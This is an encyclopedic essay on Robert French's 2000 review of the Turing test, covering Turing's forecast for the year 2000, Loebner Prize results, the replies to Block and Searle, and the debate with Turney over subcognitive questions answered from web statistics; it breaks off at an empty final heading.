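# Robert French's "The Turing Test: the first 50 years" (2000) and Turing's forecast for the end of the century

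## Turing's forecast and how machines stood in 2000

The Turing test is a conversation by text in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to replace the question whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the same paper he forecast how well computers would play the game in about fifty years. In March 2000 the cognitive scientist Robert French published a review of the debate, "The Turing Test: the first 50 years", in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and found that no machine had come close to passing. French was judging an unrestricted test, in which the interrogator may ask anything for as long as it takes. Turing's forecast required much less of a machine, so it has to be judged separately, mostly on evidence from an annual contest called the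 Loebner Prize.

### The game and the forecast

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a parlour game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, by teleprinter and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place. In the version that later writers treat as standard, a three-party test, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and must say which is the person. Questions can cover almost any subject, and Turing's samples range from a sonnet on the Forth Bridge to a chess endgame. Bluffing is also allowed, and in one sample answer the machine pauses for about 30 seconds over an addition before giving the wrong sum.

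Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game well enough that, after five minutes of questions, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent. chance" of correctly telling which player was which. He measured storage in binary digits, so 10^9 is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer of the day. Computers had easily reached that capacity by 2000. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman noted in *Turing Test*, a survey from that year, that memory and speed unimaginable in 1950 had become reality, while the forecast about the game was "still a challenge". Turing had expected the problem to be mainly one of programming.

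People often shorten the forecast, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* does when it says Turing predicted that programs would fool judges 30% of the time by 2000. That figure follows from Turing's in a three-party test, since an interrogator who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time. But Turing never mentioned 30%, and the paraphrase omits his conditions of an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The shorter form is also easy to garble. *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, gave the interrogator only a 30% chance of being right, although guessing would give 50% in a three-party test and Turing was forecasting a machine that would still lose most of its games.

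The 70% figure belongs to Turing's prediction and is not the pass mark of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters, which Turing fixed only for the prediction. He could have been badly wrong about 2000 and still have proposed a good test. For the test itself, Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with the machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing, takes this comparison to be part of the scoring. If interrogators picked the wrong person in 40% of the man-and-woman games, a machine that misled them 30% of the time would fulfil the forecast but fail the test. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a stricter standard. In a 2001 posting headed *Re: Turing Test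 question*, he argued that the test concerns a lifelong capacity that nobody can distinguish from a human one, and that plenty of things fool most people for a while.

Turing also made a forecast about language. He thought that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". No contest could settle this second forecast, because it concerns how people talk and could come true or fail whatever happened in the game. He offered both forecasts as conjectures, because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

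Turing gave a much later date in January 1952, in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion on the BBC's Third Programme with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He estimated that it would be "at least 100 years", so 2052 or later, before a machine stood any chance in the test with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". No recording exists, but the script does, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes from it in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. She takes the estimate to refute the belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the turn of the century. His two estimates are a little hard to reconcile, since the 1950 game hardly barred any questions either. Turing may have grown more cautious, but more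 likely he had a stricter standard in mind in 1952 than fooling interrogators three times in ten after five minutes.

### The Loebner Prize

For four decades nobody ran the test as a public competition. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, conceived one in 1988. According to The Dartmouth, he thought he could write a program that would pass, but found no competition to enter it in. He and the psychologist Robert Epstein set up an annual prize, first contested at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. The prize for the most human program each year was $1,500 at first, and later $2,000 and a bronze medal. Loebner also promised $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program to pass an unrestricted test.

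The computer scientist Stuart Shieber served as a referee that day and became the contest's best-informed critic. Shieber (1994) writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the prize committee, led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw early on that no program had any chance of passing the test as Turing had described it, so the committee restricted it. Each terminal had a single topic, and judges had to stay on it and talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

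Six programs entered. Four people were supposed to compete against them, but rented equipment failed and only two could take part. The organizers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average the judges ranked both people above all the programs, but five of the ten judges put the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, on the human side of the line. Judges put two other programs there a total of three times, so they mistook a program for a person in eight of sixty verdicts, or 13%. Three judges also took one of the people for a computer. She had chosen Shakespeare as her topic, and one judge thought that no human could know so much about it.

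The contest's conditions explain most of why PC Therapist appeared to beat Turing's figure nine years early. Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic. As Shieber observed, this is a style and not a topic, and it meant that nonsensical replies fit the program's advertised description. The program's technique came largely from ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and returns the user's own sentences with the pronouns switched. A judge who remarked on the weather and asked for a joke got a stock line about the weather, followed by the judge's own words turned into a question. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and then suggested repeating a question several times, but the rules forbade both methods.

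The scoring may also have helped the programs. The judges knew that at least two of the terminals had people behind them, and after the equipment failure there were exactly two. A judge who mistook a person for a machine therefore had to mistake a machine for a person to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two of the mistakes, but Shieber thought that concession was enough. Even without this flaw, ten judges are too few. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trial that small gives no strong grounds for any conclusion about an average interrogator.

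Shieber's larger objection was to holding the contest at all. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which offered £5,000 in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course, and which a team won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. That prize worked, Shieber argued, because its purpose was clear and the task lay only just beyond existing technology. The Turing test lay so far beyond it that a yearly prize would go to whoever exploited the rules best. (He added that Weintraub, who had done so elegantly, deserved to win.)

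The organizers dropped the fixed topics in 1995, so judges could now ask about anything. PC Therapist won that year, its fourth victory, still relying on non sequiturs. The 1997 winner, Converse, used a different trick, which Saygin and colleagues found rather impressive. It opened by asking whether the judge had seen a particular story on CNN the night before, then used almost the same lines with every judge, whatever the judge typed. Saygin and colleagues thought the programs were improving from year to year, though none had won the grand prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is harsher about the decade's transcripts. It says that several not very subtle lines of questioning would have exposed every entrant, and that none came near the standard of Turing's forecast.

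### The contest of January 2000

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, brought the contest there in January 2000 because of the date. He told The Dartmouth beforehand that he wanted to see how Turing's prediction compared with reality. The contest was part of a conference called "Turing 2000". Six programs and four people took part. The judges talked with each of the ten for about fifteen minutes, ranked them from most to least human, and rated them on responsiveness and "human quality". The winner was Alice, a program by Richard Wallace of San Francisco.

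According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest*, the judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. One question that worked well against the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down. A person can answer by picturing the letter turned over, which a program that only matches keywords can't do. Moor thought the entries were not much better than those of earlier years, and said that machines often missed the point of a question.

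The judges erred 9% of the time at the five-minute mark, where Turing had expected at least 30%, but the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. In a three-party test, an interrogator who mistakes the machine for the person also misidentifies the person. At Dartmouth the judges assessed ten contestants and could make either mistake without the other, and the newspaper's single accuracy figure combined the two. Three of the four people were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge. The baseline for accuracy also differs, since a judge who called all ten contestants computers would have scored 60%.

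This makes only a limited difference. If the 91% covers all ten contestants, 60 of every 100 verdicts concern programs and 9 are wrong. The programs would then have fooled the judges at most 15% of the time, and less if any of the errors were about people. If the figure covers the programs alone, the rate is 9%. Either way, the six programs together fooled the judges at most half as often as Turing had forecast.

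More seriously, this figure is an average over six programs, while Turing's forecast was about what it would be *possible* to program, so the best program's result is the relevant one. In 1991 the average was 13%, but the best program reached 50%. A pooled percentage cannot rule out a similar gap at Dartmouth, although the 1991 winner was protected by a fixed topic and by instructions to the judges not to probe, and Alice had no fixed topic.

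Moor then declared the forecast disconfirmed, citing the result of the 2000 contest and the lack of any serious competitor in prospect from artificial intelligence research. The second ground matters because the failure of amateurs and small developers at Dartmouth did not show that the task was impossible, and a better program at a well-funded laboratory would have borne out Turing's forecast even if it had not entered the contest. One could still object that hardly anyone had tried, and Moor's own explanation partly supports this. In a passage quoted by Salon (2003), he wrote that many researchers had no use for the test because their projects "have nothing to do with human linguistic performance". But Turing had put a date on his forecast, and at that date nobody could point to a machine that met it.

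Moor did not think this counted against the test, which he still saw as a long-range challenge. He had long defended it as a way of gathering evidence that a machine thinks, though later findings might overturn that evidence, and he rejected the common reading of it as a definition of thinking. He asked how anyone could deny at least some intelligence to a computer that conversed as routinely and as well as IBM's Deep Blue played chess, if nobody had reason to suspect a trick.

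## What French's 2000 article said

Robert French worked in the psychology department of the University of Liège in Belgium when he wrote his review, which the journal ran as an opinion piece. The review covers half a century of argument in about seven pages, giving most papers a few sentences each. French had himself argued since 1988 that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass the test, and he presents this work in the third person, as one of the developments of the period.

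For French, a machine passes only if the interrogator cannot tell it from the person. He summarizes Turing's central claim as one about a machine that could "flawlessly imitate a human's unrestricted conversation". Passing would be enough to show intelligence, but failing would show nothing, since many people would also fail in the computer's place.

### How the question changed

French organizes his history of the Turing Test around a change in what writers asked about it. Early writers mostly assumed that somebody would build a machine that could pass the test, and argued about whether passing would prove it intelligent. As artificial intelligence research ran into trouble, writers began to ask whether any machine could pass.

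As evidence, he first cites the founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky, who headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

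French finds a parallel change among people writing about the test. In 1971 the philosopher Richard Purtill granted that a computer able to play the full "any question" game might make us consider it capable of thought, but he thought such a computer so improbable that the matter was academic. In 1973 P. H. Millar complained that the test imposes human aims and a human cultural background on the machine. He wanted to let machines, or Martians, show intelligence through behaviour suited to their own purposes. In 1985 Daniel Dennett accepted that passing would prove intelligence, but wrote that many people had underestimated the test because they had not thought imaginatively about it.

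The history is less tidy than this. Purtill's doubts came eleven years before Minsky's sober assessment, and Millar objected more to the test's bias than to its difficulty. The two most cited papers of the early 1980s, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* and John Searle's on the "Chinese Room", still addressed the old question, as French acknowledges. French had also described the debate differently ten years earlier, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). There he separated Turing's philosophical claim, that a machine that passed would be intelligent, from his pragmatic claim, that people could build one before long. French accepted the philosophical claim and attacked the pragmatic one, and he remarked that most philosophers since 1950 had concentrated almost exclusively on the philosophical claim. If he was right, the change he describes in 2000 was largely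 the work of a minority that included him.

### The replies to Block and Searle

Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and storing in a machine those in which one party's side makes sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. Each new remark from the interrogator narrows the list, and the machine picks again from what remains until the hour is up. This machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

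French objects that the list would be impossibly long. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every sentence, a problem called combinatorial explosion, and reaches 10^1500 for a one-hour conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The figure comes from Block, who starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes (arbitrarily, he says) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences per hour, which gives (10^15)^100. French calls these 10^1500 possibilities 20-word strings, but each is a whole conversation of 100 such sentences. Block had answered the objection by saying that his machine need only be logically possible. French quotes that answer and replies that Block is then no longer talking about the Turing test, because Turing meant real computers.

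This does not answer Block's claim. Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone says. That view has to hold in every possible case, so one possible machine with the capacity but no intelligence refutes it, even if nobody could ever build the machine. French is open to this objection because he calls the test an operational definition of intelligence.

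His reply does work for a weaker view, that passing is strong evidence of intelligence. If a real machine passed, nobody would need to worry that it was looking up its answers in a list of 10^1500 conversations. Turing seems to have held something like this weaker view. He told BBC listeners in 1952 that he did not want to define thinking, according to IEEE Spectrum, and he and Max Newman also raised the feasibility problem, saying that a search of this kind might take "thousands of millions of years". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reads Turing as claiming only that successful conversation gives us good grounds for supposing intelligence.

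French's second objection is that Block's machine could not answer an interrogator who asked whether the invented word "splugpud" sounds pretty. But Block's list includes every string of letters that a person can type, so it already contains that question and a reply. Invented words only make the list longer, and its length was already French's first objection.

French also leaves out Block's suggestion that a smaller machine might be feasible. Storing the conversations as a branching tree would avoid much duplication, and the test could use the 850 words of Basic English. Real people also get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most of them might manage with a few trees and some of ELIZA's tricks. Block admits that these measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thinks they might do so for long enough. By 2000 the Loebner entrants,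 which relied heavily on tricks like ELIZA's, had given little support to this idea.

Another reply to Block does not depend on size. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, whose subtitle calls Block's argument unsound, argues that the decisive fact about the machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block's example does not show that we have to look inside. This would be a better defence of the test than French's, because it addresses Block's thought experiment on its own terms.

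Searle's 1980 thought experiment puts a person who knows no Chinese in a room with rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The person uses the rules to send back perfect answers to written questions from outside without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer could likewise pass the test in Chinese without understanding the language. French offers "one simple refutation", in which the questioner distorts the last character of a question so that it looks obscene but remains legible, and asks whether that character would embarrass a very shy young woman. The rules would have to cover every possible distortion of every input, so the number of rules would again become enormous.

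French's example of distorted characters would defeat a table pairing each input with an output. But a program can also work out an answer from the shapes it receives. If someone wrote a program of manageable size that passed the test, the person in Searle's room could carry it out by hand, and Searle would still ask where the understanding was. French's example also breaks the rules of the game as he describes it, since questions travel by teletype, which cannot send a distorted character. Block and Searle both begin by assuming that a machine passes. In his replies, French mostly rejects that assumption, which leaves their question unanswered.

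### Restricted tests and the Loebner Prize

French makes a better case against restricted tests. One of the two problems he raises is that nobody can say clearly what belongs to a topic. If the topic is international politics, "Did Ronald Reagan wear a shirt when he met with Mikhail Gorbachev?" looks like an off-topic trick question. The same question about Gandhi and Churchill is fair, because Gandhi went shirtless to meetings with British statesmen to make a political point. A referee needs to know that before ruling on the question, so no rule written in advance will separate fair questions from off-topic ones.

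The other problem is deciding when a topic has become too narrow. French discusses PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. According to Saygin and colleagues, in trials in the early 1970s, eight psychiatrists interviewed patients and the program by teletype, without knowing that any interviewee might be a program, and another 33 read the transcripts. When Colby's team then asked both groups to tell the patients from the program, the psychiatrists did no better than chance. In a further trial by post, 48% of psychiatrists were right. Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, responded to Colby's claims by jokingly announcing a program that simulated infant autism and needed no computer, only an electric typewriter that hummed no matter what anyone typed.

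Weizenbaum's point also applies to Turing's forecast, though French does not make the connection. A success rate of 48% is far below the 70% Turing allowed the interrogator, so on the number alone PARRY fulfilled the forecast almost thirty years early. It did so because people expect strange and irrelevant answers from a paranoid patient. Restricted tests can still be useful, and Saygin and colleagues suggest them for judging tutoring systems and computer help services.

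French's argument has less force against the Loebner Prize as it stood in 2000. He says that the contest restricted questions "initially", and the organizers had dropped the fixed topics five years earlier. Against the later contests he offers mainly opinion. He quotes Dennett's remark that passing the test is not a sensible goal for serious research, adds that few serious scholars of the test, himself included, take the competition seriously, and mentions that Minsky had offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Hugh Loebner to end it. (Loebner declared Minsky a co-sponsor, because the contest would end once a program won the grand prize.)

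### The verdict and the forecast

French gives his verdict in half a sentence, writing that to date "nothing has come remotely close to passing an unrestricted Turing Test". He cites no contest scores or transcripts in support, and refers readers to Stuart Shieber's critique for more on the Loebner Prize. The closest he comes to further evidence is a box on Stevan Harnad's ranking of Turing tests by difficulty. Harnad placed current research at the level of "toys", which handle only a fragment of what people can do, and said it had not yet entered the ranking proper.

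French does not mention Turing's forecast in the article. He leaves out the 70% figure, the five minutes of questioning, and the date, which had just arrived. He knew of the forecast, because he had quoted it in endnote 7 of his 1990 paper and explained that fifty years meant the year 2000. In that note he also wrote that current discussions largely ignored the length of the questioning, and he proposed treating it as one of the test's parameters. He said he had kept his own list of questions short, in the spirit of Turing's five minutes, but it had between fifty and a hundred questions, which would leave three to six seconds for each.

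Turing's forecast could have come true even if nothing has come close to passing an unrestricted test. A program might fool average interrogators in three out of ten five-minute games, while a skilled interrogator always exposes it within an hour. That program would fulfil the forecast but fail the test as French defines it. Any machine that could pass the unrestricted test would also fulfil the forecast, because interrogators who could not tell it from a person would be guessing, and right only about half the time. So if the forecast failed, no machine of the day could pass the unrestricted test.

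French presumably thought that Turing's forecast had failed too, since a program that did well enough to meet it with no topic barred would have come at least "remotely" close. But he did not say so, and he measured nothing. The evidence on whether the forecast failed is the contest record, including the Dartmouth scores on which James Moor based his grading.

The other fiftieth-year review, a 56-page paper by Saygin and colleagues in *Minds and Machines*, does assess the forecast. It quotes Turing's prediction in full and concludes that "we have failed to fulfill Turing's prophecy". Saygin and colleagues base this on the programs' transcripts, not on an error rate. They are more cautious than French about the future. They agree with him that the test is very hard and allow that passing it may be impossible, but they find that no argument so far, including French's, establishes that it is.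 They also discuss Block at much greater length than French does, and credit him with exposing a weakness in judging minds by behaviour alone, though they think behaviour is still the best evidence available.

### French's predictions

French thought people would remember the test despite its failure as a research goal. He considered it "not unreasonable" to argue that researchers should study narrower abilities, such as analogy-making and vision, instead of trying to pass the test. But when the philosopher Blay Whitby wrote that the test had been "consigned to history" since 1990, French answered that people would still be discussing Turing's arguments in 300 years.

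French doubted that robots would ever simulate people perfectly, but he thought that in the far future they might have enough cognitive ability to raise moral questions about destroying or exploiting them. People would then have to ask how much the machines were like us, and French predicted that they would judge this with something very much like Turing's test.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with his earlier criticisms. In 1990 he had complained that the test "admits of no degrees", but a measure of how much a machine resembles us needs degrees. He had also argued that the test detects only human intelligence. That may suit a measure of likeness to people, but it makes moral protection depend on that likeness, and Millar's Martians would score badly however intelligent they were.

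## The argument that a machine must have lived a human life

French argued against Turing's pragmatic claim that people could soon build a machine that passes the test. He holds that a computer without a human-like body or human experience cannot pass an unrestricted test. He gave a short first version of the argument in *Subcognitive Probing* (1988) and the full version in his 1990 paper.

According to French, people answer many ordinary questions by drawing on unconscious associations, which they pick up by living in a human body and a particular culture. An interrogator can find out beforehand what answers these associations usually produce. A computer that has not lived such a life lacks the associations, he argues, so its answers will differ from human ones, and enough questions will expose it. French allows that someone might in theory build a machine that falls off bicycles and tastes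 strawberries as we do, but he assumes that nobody will in the foreseeable future.

### The seagull test

French introduces the argument with a parable. On a large Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers try to define flying. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds do, or as having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. Instead, they adopt the Seagull Test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other an inventor's machine, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which. The test rightly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, bats and albatrosses would fail too, and perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. French thinks the Turing test is likewise a test of intelligence "as practiced by a human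 being".

The parable shows that a test of this form can be much narrower than the ability it tests for. It doesn't show that the Turing test is that narrow, since typed conversation might hide the differences between a person and a machine better than radar hides those between a seagull and a helicopter. To show that, French needs questions that reveal the differences between a person and a machine.

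### Subcognitive questions

French calls a question subcognitive if its answer reveals unconscious mental structure, above all the network of associations that people build from experience. The interrogator first puts her questions to a sample of people from the same culture as the human player. Their average answers form what French later named the Human Subcognitive Profile. She then asks both players the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the Profile as the human. In the 1988 version, she polled a single assistant, and French wrote that the player whose answers were closest to the assistant's would "without doubt" be the human. By 1990, she polled a group, and he had softened this to "almost certainly".

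His opening examples rely on associative priming. People recognize "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The interrogator measures such recognition times the day before the test and then times both players on the same task. To match the human times, a machine would need to know how strongly people associate any two concepts, such as successive steps in baking a cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing put the players in a separate room to rule out irrelevant clues, and that the rules could also conceal response times. French expected critics to call these questions unfair, so he went on to questions that need no timing.

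In one group, the players rate invented names from 0 to 10. French thinks "Flugblogs" would be an awful name for a Kellogg's cereal because it calls up words like "ugh", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear but not a glamorous film star. It calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" becomes endearing next to a toy, as in the tale of the Ugly Duckling. A machine cannot look these words up, and programmers could not poll people about all of them and store the results, because the number of possible invented words is practically endless.

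Another group of questions uses everyday words in the form "Rate Xs as Ys". French suggests a rating of about 4 out of 10 for dry leaves as hiding places, and 3 or 4 for radios as musical instruments, partly because the composer John Cage wrote a piece for radios. He also proposes rating grand pianos as wheelbarrows and banana splits as medicine.

This assumes that people's answers agree well enough to form a profile. French gave his own intuitions in 1990 and reported no survey. At least one author of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry thinks "Flugly" is an entirely wrong name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "fugly", a word from the author's college days. The entry adds that the answer about grand pianos might depend on whether the piano has wheels. A few such disagreements would not ruin a profile built from fifty or a hundred questions, but they show that French's intuitions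 cannot replace the survey.

The rule for picking out the human also has a flaw, because every real person departs from the average on some questions. A machine that always gave the average answer would be closer to the Profile than any real person, so the interrogator would choose it as the human. In his 2000 review, French mentions having shown that a "mindless program" equipped with the Profile could pass the Inverted Turing Test, a variant in which the machine has to tell people from machines as a human judge would. His case therefore depends on the machine being unable to obtain or predict the answers.

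### Why French thinks nobody can ban such questions

French argues that an organizer could not simply forbid subcognitive questions, because nobody can separate them from the rest. Intelligence involves sorting things into categories and seeing analogies, and both rely on loose associations. Shoes are not food, for example, but they might seem like food to someone who has not eaten for ten days. A ban strict enough to work would leave only questions like "What is the capital of France?" It would exclude even Turing's own examples. In one, which Copeland quotes, the interrogator asks whether "a winter's day" would do in Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

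This is a good argument against a ban, because the ban would remove the questions that make the test worth passing. But it only establishes that ordinary conversation draws on human associations. French also needs to show that a machine can get those associations only by living a human life.

### Questions about the body

Turing had written that his game drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". French denied that such a line exists. In 1990 he imagined a person like us in every way except that their eyes were on their knees. This person would experience riding a bicycle, crawling and wearing long trousers differently, and would form associations different enough for a Turing test to detect.

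*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) proposed questions that probe the body more directly. One asks the players to press their palms together, fold down only the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to move the other fingers apart one pair at a time. People cannot separate their ring fingers. Another asks whether holding Coca-Cola in the mouth feels more like cold water on the head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up or a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone French had asked chose the foot. In a third, each player puts their nose to a mark on the screen while letters flash at various places, some in the blind spot of a human eye. A person would miss those letters, so a machine would have to act as if it had missed them too.

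The examples vary in strength. Turing's interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a machine only has to report what a person would report. French states the fact about ring fingers in one sentence, which a machine could learn by reading. He says he is keeping to an exchange of typed text, but the flashing letters go beyond that. The Coca-Cola question is the strongest example, because people can answer it at once even though, French says, they have never thought about it before.

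French concedes that many intelligent people would fail the test, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities. He considers this irrelevant when the only aim is to unmask a computer. But it is a real problem for the procedure, because if the human player is unusual and the machine gives fairly typical answers, the interrogator will mistake the human for the machine.

### Does it matter that the test excludes other intelligences?

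Turing had anticipated part of French's complaint. He considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called the objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls the charge of chauvinism "completely beside the point", because Turing never says that everything intelligent can converse with us.

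This reply deals with the complaint that the test excludes other kinds of intelligence. A helicopter's failure in the Seagull Test isn't evidence that it can't fly, and French agrees that failing the Turing test proves nothing. But the reply doesn't answer his attack on the pragmatic claim, because that concerns what machines can do, or his complaint that the test is useless in practice. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French imagines sports professors whose test of strength is lifting a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands. When critics worry about trickery, the professors raise the weight to 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test can't be used to measure anybody's strength. French aimed this at Stevan Harnad and others who wanted a Turing test in which the interrogator could also see and touch the machine.

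The Turing test is useless in this way only if no machine can pass it, so this complaint also depends on French's claim about subcognitive questions. Turing's forecast does not depend on that claim, because it concerns an average interrogator with five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few interrogators would think of such questions. An average interrogator would also lack the survey results needed to judge the answers.

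### Turney's reply from web statistics

Peter Turney, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, agreed with French that the test is too strong, but not with the reason he gave. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, argued that a computer could find human associations in what people write. His program, PMI-IR, measures how often words appear near each other. For two words A and B, the full score is

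log₂ [ p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ]

where p(A) is the probability that a page contains A, and p(A and B) is the probability that the two occur together. If the words are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The more often they occur together beyond chance, the higher the score. When the program compares several choices of B for the same A, p(A) never changes, so the ranking depends only on p(A and B) / p(B), the share of pages containing B that also have A nearby. Turney estimated this from page counts in AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English pages. "Nearby" meant within ten words.

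Turney had built the program to find synonyms. It scored 74% on 80 questions from a test of English for foreign students, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. He wrote the search queries for French's questions himself. He assumed that a machine could imitate conscious human reasoning, and that only the unconscious associations were in dispute. He allowed himself one try at each question and fixed the scale in advance, to avoid adjusting the queries until the answers looked right. The lowest share in each group would get 1, the highest 10, and the others would fall proportionately between them.

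No web page could be expected to discuss "Flugly" as a name, so Turney searched for similar ones. AltaVista needed at least three letters before a wildcard, which reduced the name to "Flu" followed by up to five more characters. For the actress, he counted the pages containing both "actress" and "glamorous", and then those that also had a "Flu" word near "actress". His counts for the names and for three would-be musical instruments were:

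| Question | Pages with the words nearby | Pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for a glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| "Flugly" for an accountant in a W.C. Fields movie | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 | 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 | 1,880 | 10 |

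The names are ranked in the order French would give them, and the 4 for radios matches his guess from 1990. According to Turney, an informal survey found the answers human-like, and French seemed to agree in correspondence.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The scale always gives one item a 1 and another a 10, so once the order of a group of three was settled, only the middle rating could vary. French thought "Flugly" worked perfectly for the accountant, who got a 2. The only match for the actress was a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, where "Fluid" appeared near "actress". Without that page, the accountant would have scored 3. Turney also had the program rate five smells by whether they appeared near "nice" or "bad". Newly cut grass got a 10 because of one page, and a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a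 5 because the program found nothing and used its default.

Turney's program did not need to perform well, because he was answering a claim about what is possible. He responded to the objection that a computer with access to the web is not really disembodied by saying that reading is no substitute for having a body. This seems right, and it is also why his approach threatens French's argument. If people write down enough of what they learn by living, a machine might pick up the associations from text without having lived a human life.

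### French and Labiouse's answer

French and his Liège colleague Christophe Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001). They asked 26 undergraduates at Willamette University in Oregon to rate lawyers as various things, and ran the same questions through Turney's method. The students found lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. Turney's method rated lawyers highest as computers, cats and telephones. It gave slimeballs 1.06, its lowest rating, and bastards 1.15, about the same as kangaroos at 1.17.

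They then had the program rate how well 19 first names, ten Jewish and nine Arab, suited an Israeli minister and a Palestinian minister. People would expect a name that suits one to be wrong for the other, but the program's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. When the program rated ten men's and ten women's names for a father and for a mother, the correlation was 0.99, and "John" ranked first for both. French and Labiouse did not poll people about the names, but a poll was hardly necessary.

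French and Labiouse blame the reliance of Turney's program on co-occurrence. The program does well on synonym tests because writers avoid repeating a word, so synonyms turn up near each other. But "father" and "mother" also turn up near each other, and that doesn't make "John" a good name for a mother. They also criticize the "Flugly" queries for cutting the name to "Flu", which removes the "ugly" that makes it a bad name for an actress. The same cut would give the same result for "Fluviana", which might suit an actress. Turney had left W.C. Fields out of the queries because he feared finding too few pages, although that name got more hits than "cow". French and Labiouse think the question depends almost entirely on how Fields would have drawled "Flugly".

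Some of the failures may come from Turney's shortcut rather than from co-occurrence itself. He could ignore how common A was because A stayed the same while B varied, but in the lawyers question A varies and B stays the same. If French and Labiouse followed his pattern for musical instruments, they divided every count by the number of pages mentioning lawyers, and "computers" would score higher than "slimeballs" just because it is a much more common word. They do not print their queries, but this explanation fits the results, including John's success as a name for both parents. The full formula corrects for how common both words are, but it might still have given poor results for fathers and mothers, because they appear in so many of the same passages.

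The failures are also weak evidence for French's larger claim. A program does not need a body to learn that mothers are women or that Yasser is an Arab name, because it can learn both from plenty of text. French and Labiouse in effect admit this when they write that the program could not learn such things "either through experience or by having been explicitly programmed". Their case against Turney's program is convincing, but a better program might learn more from the same pages.

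### The interrogator who screens her questions

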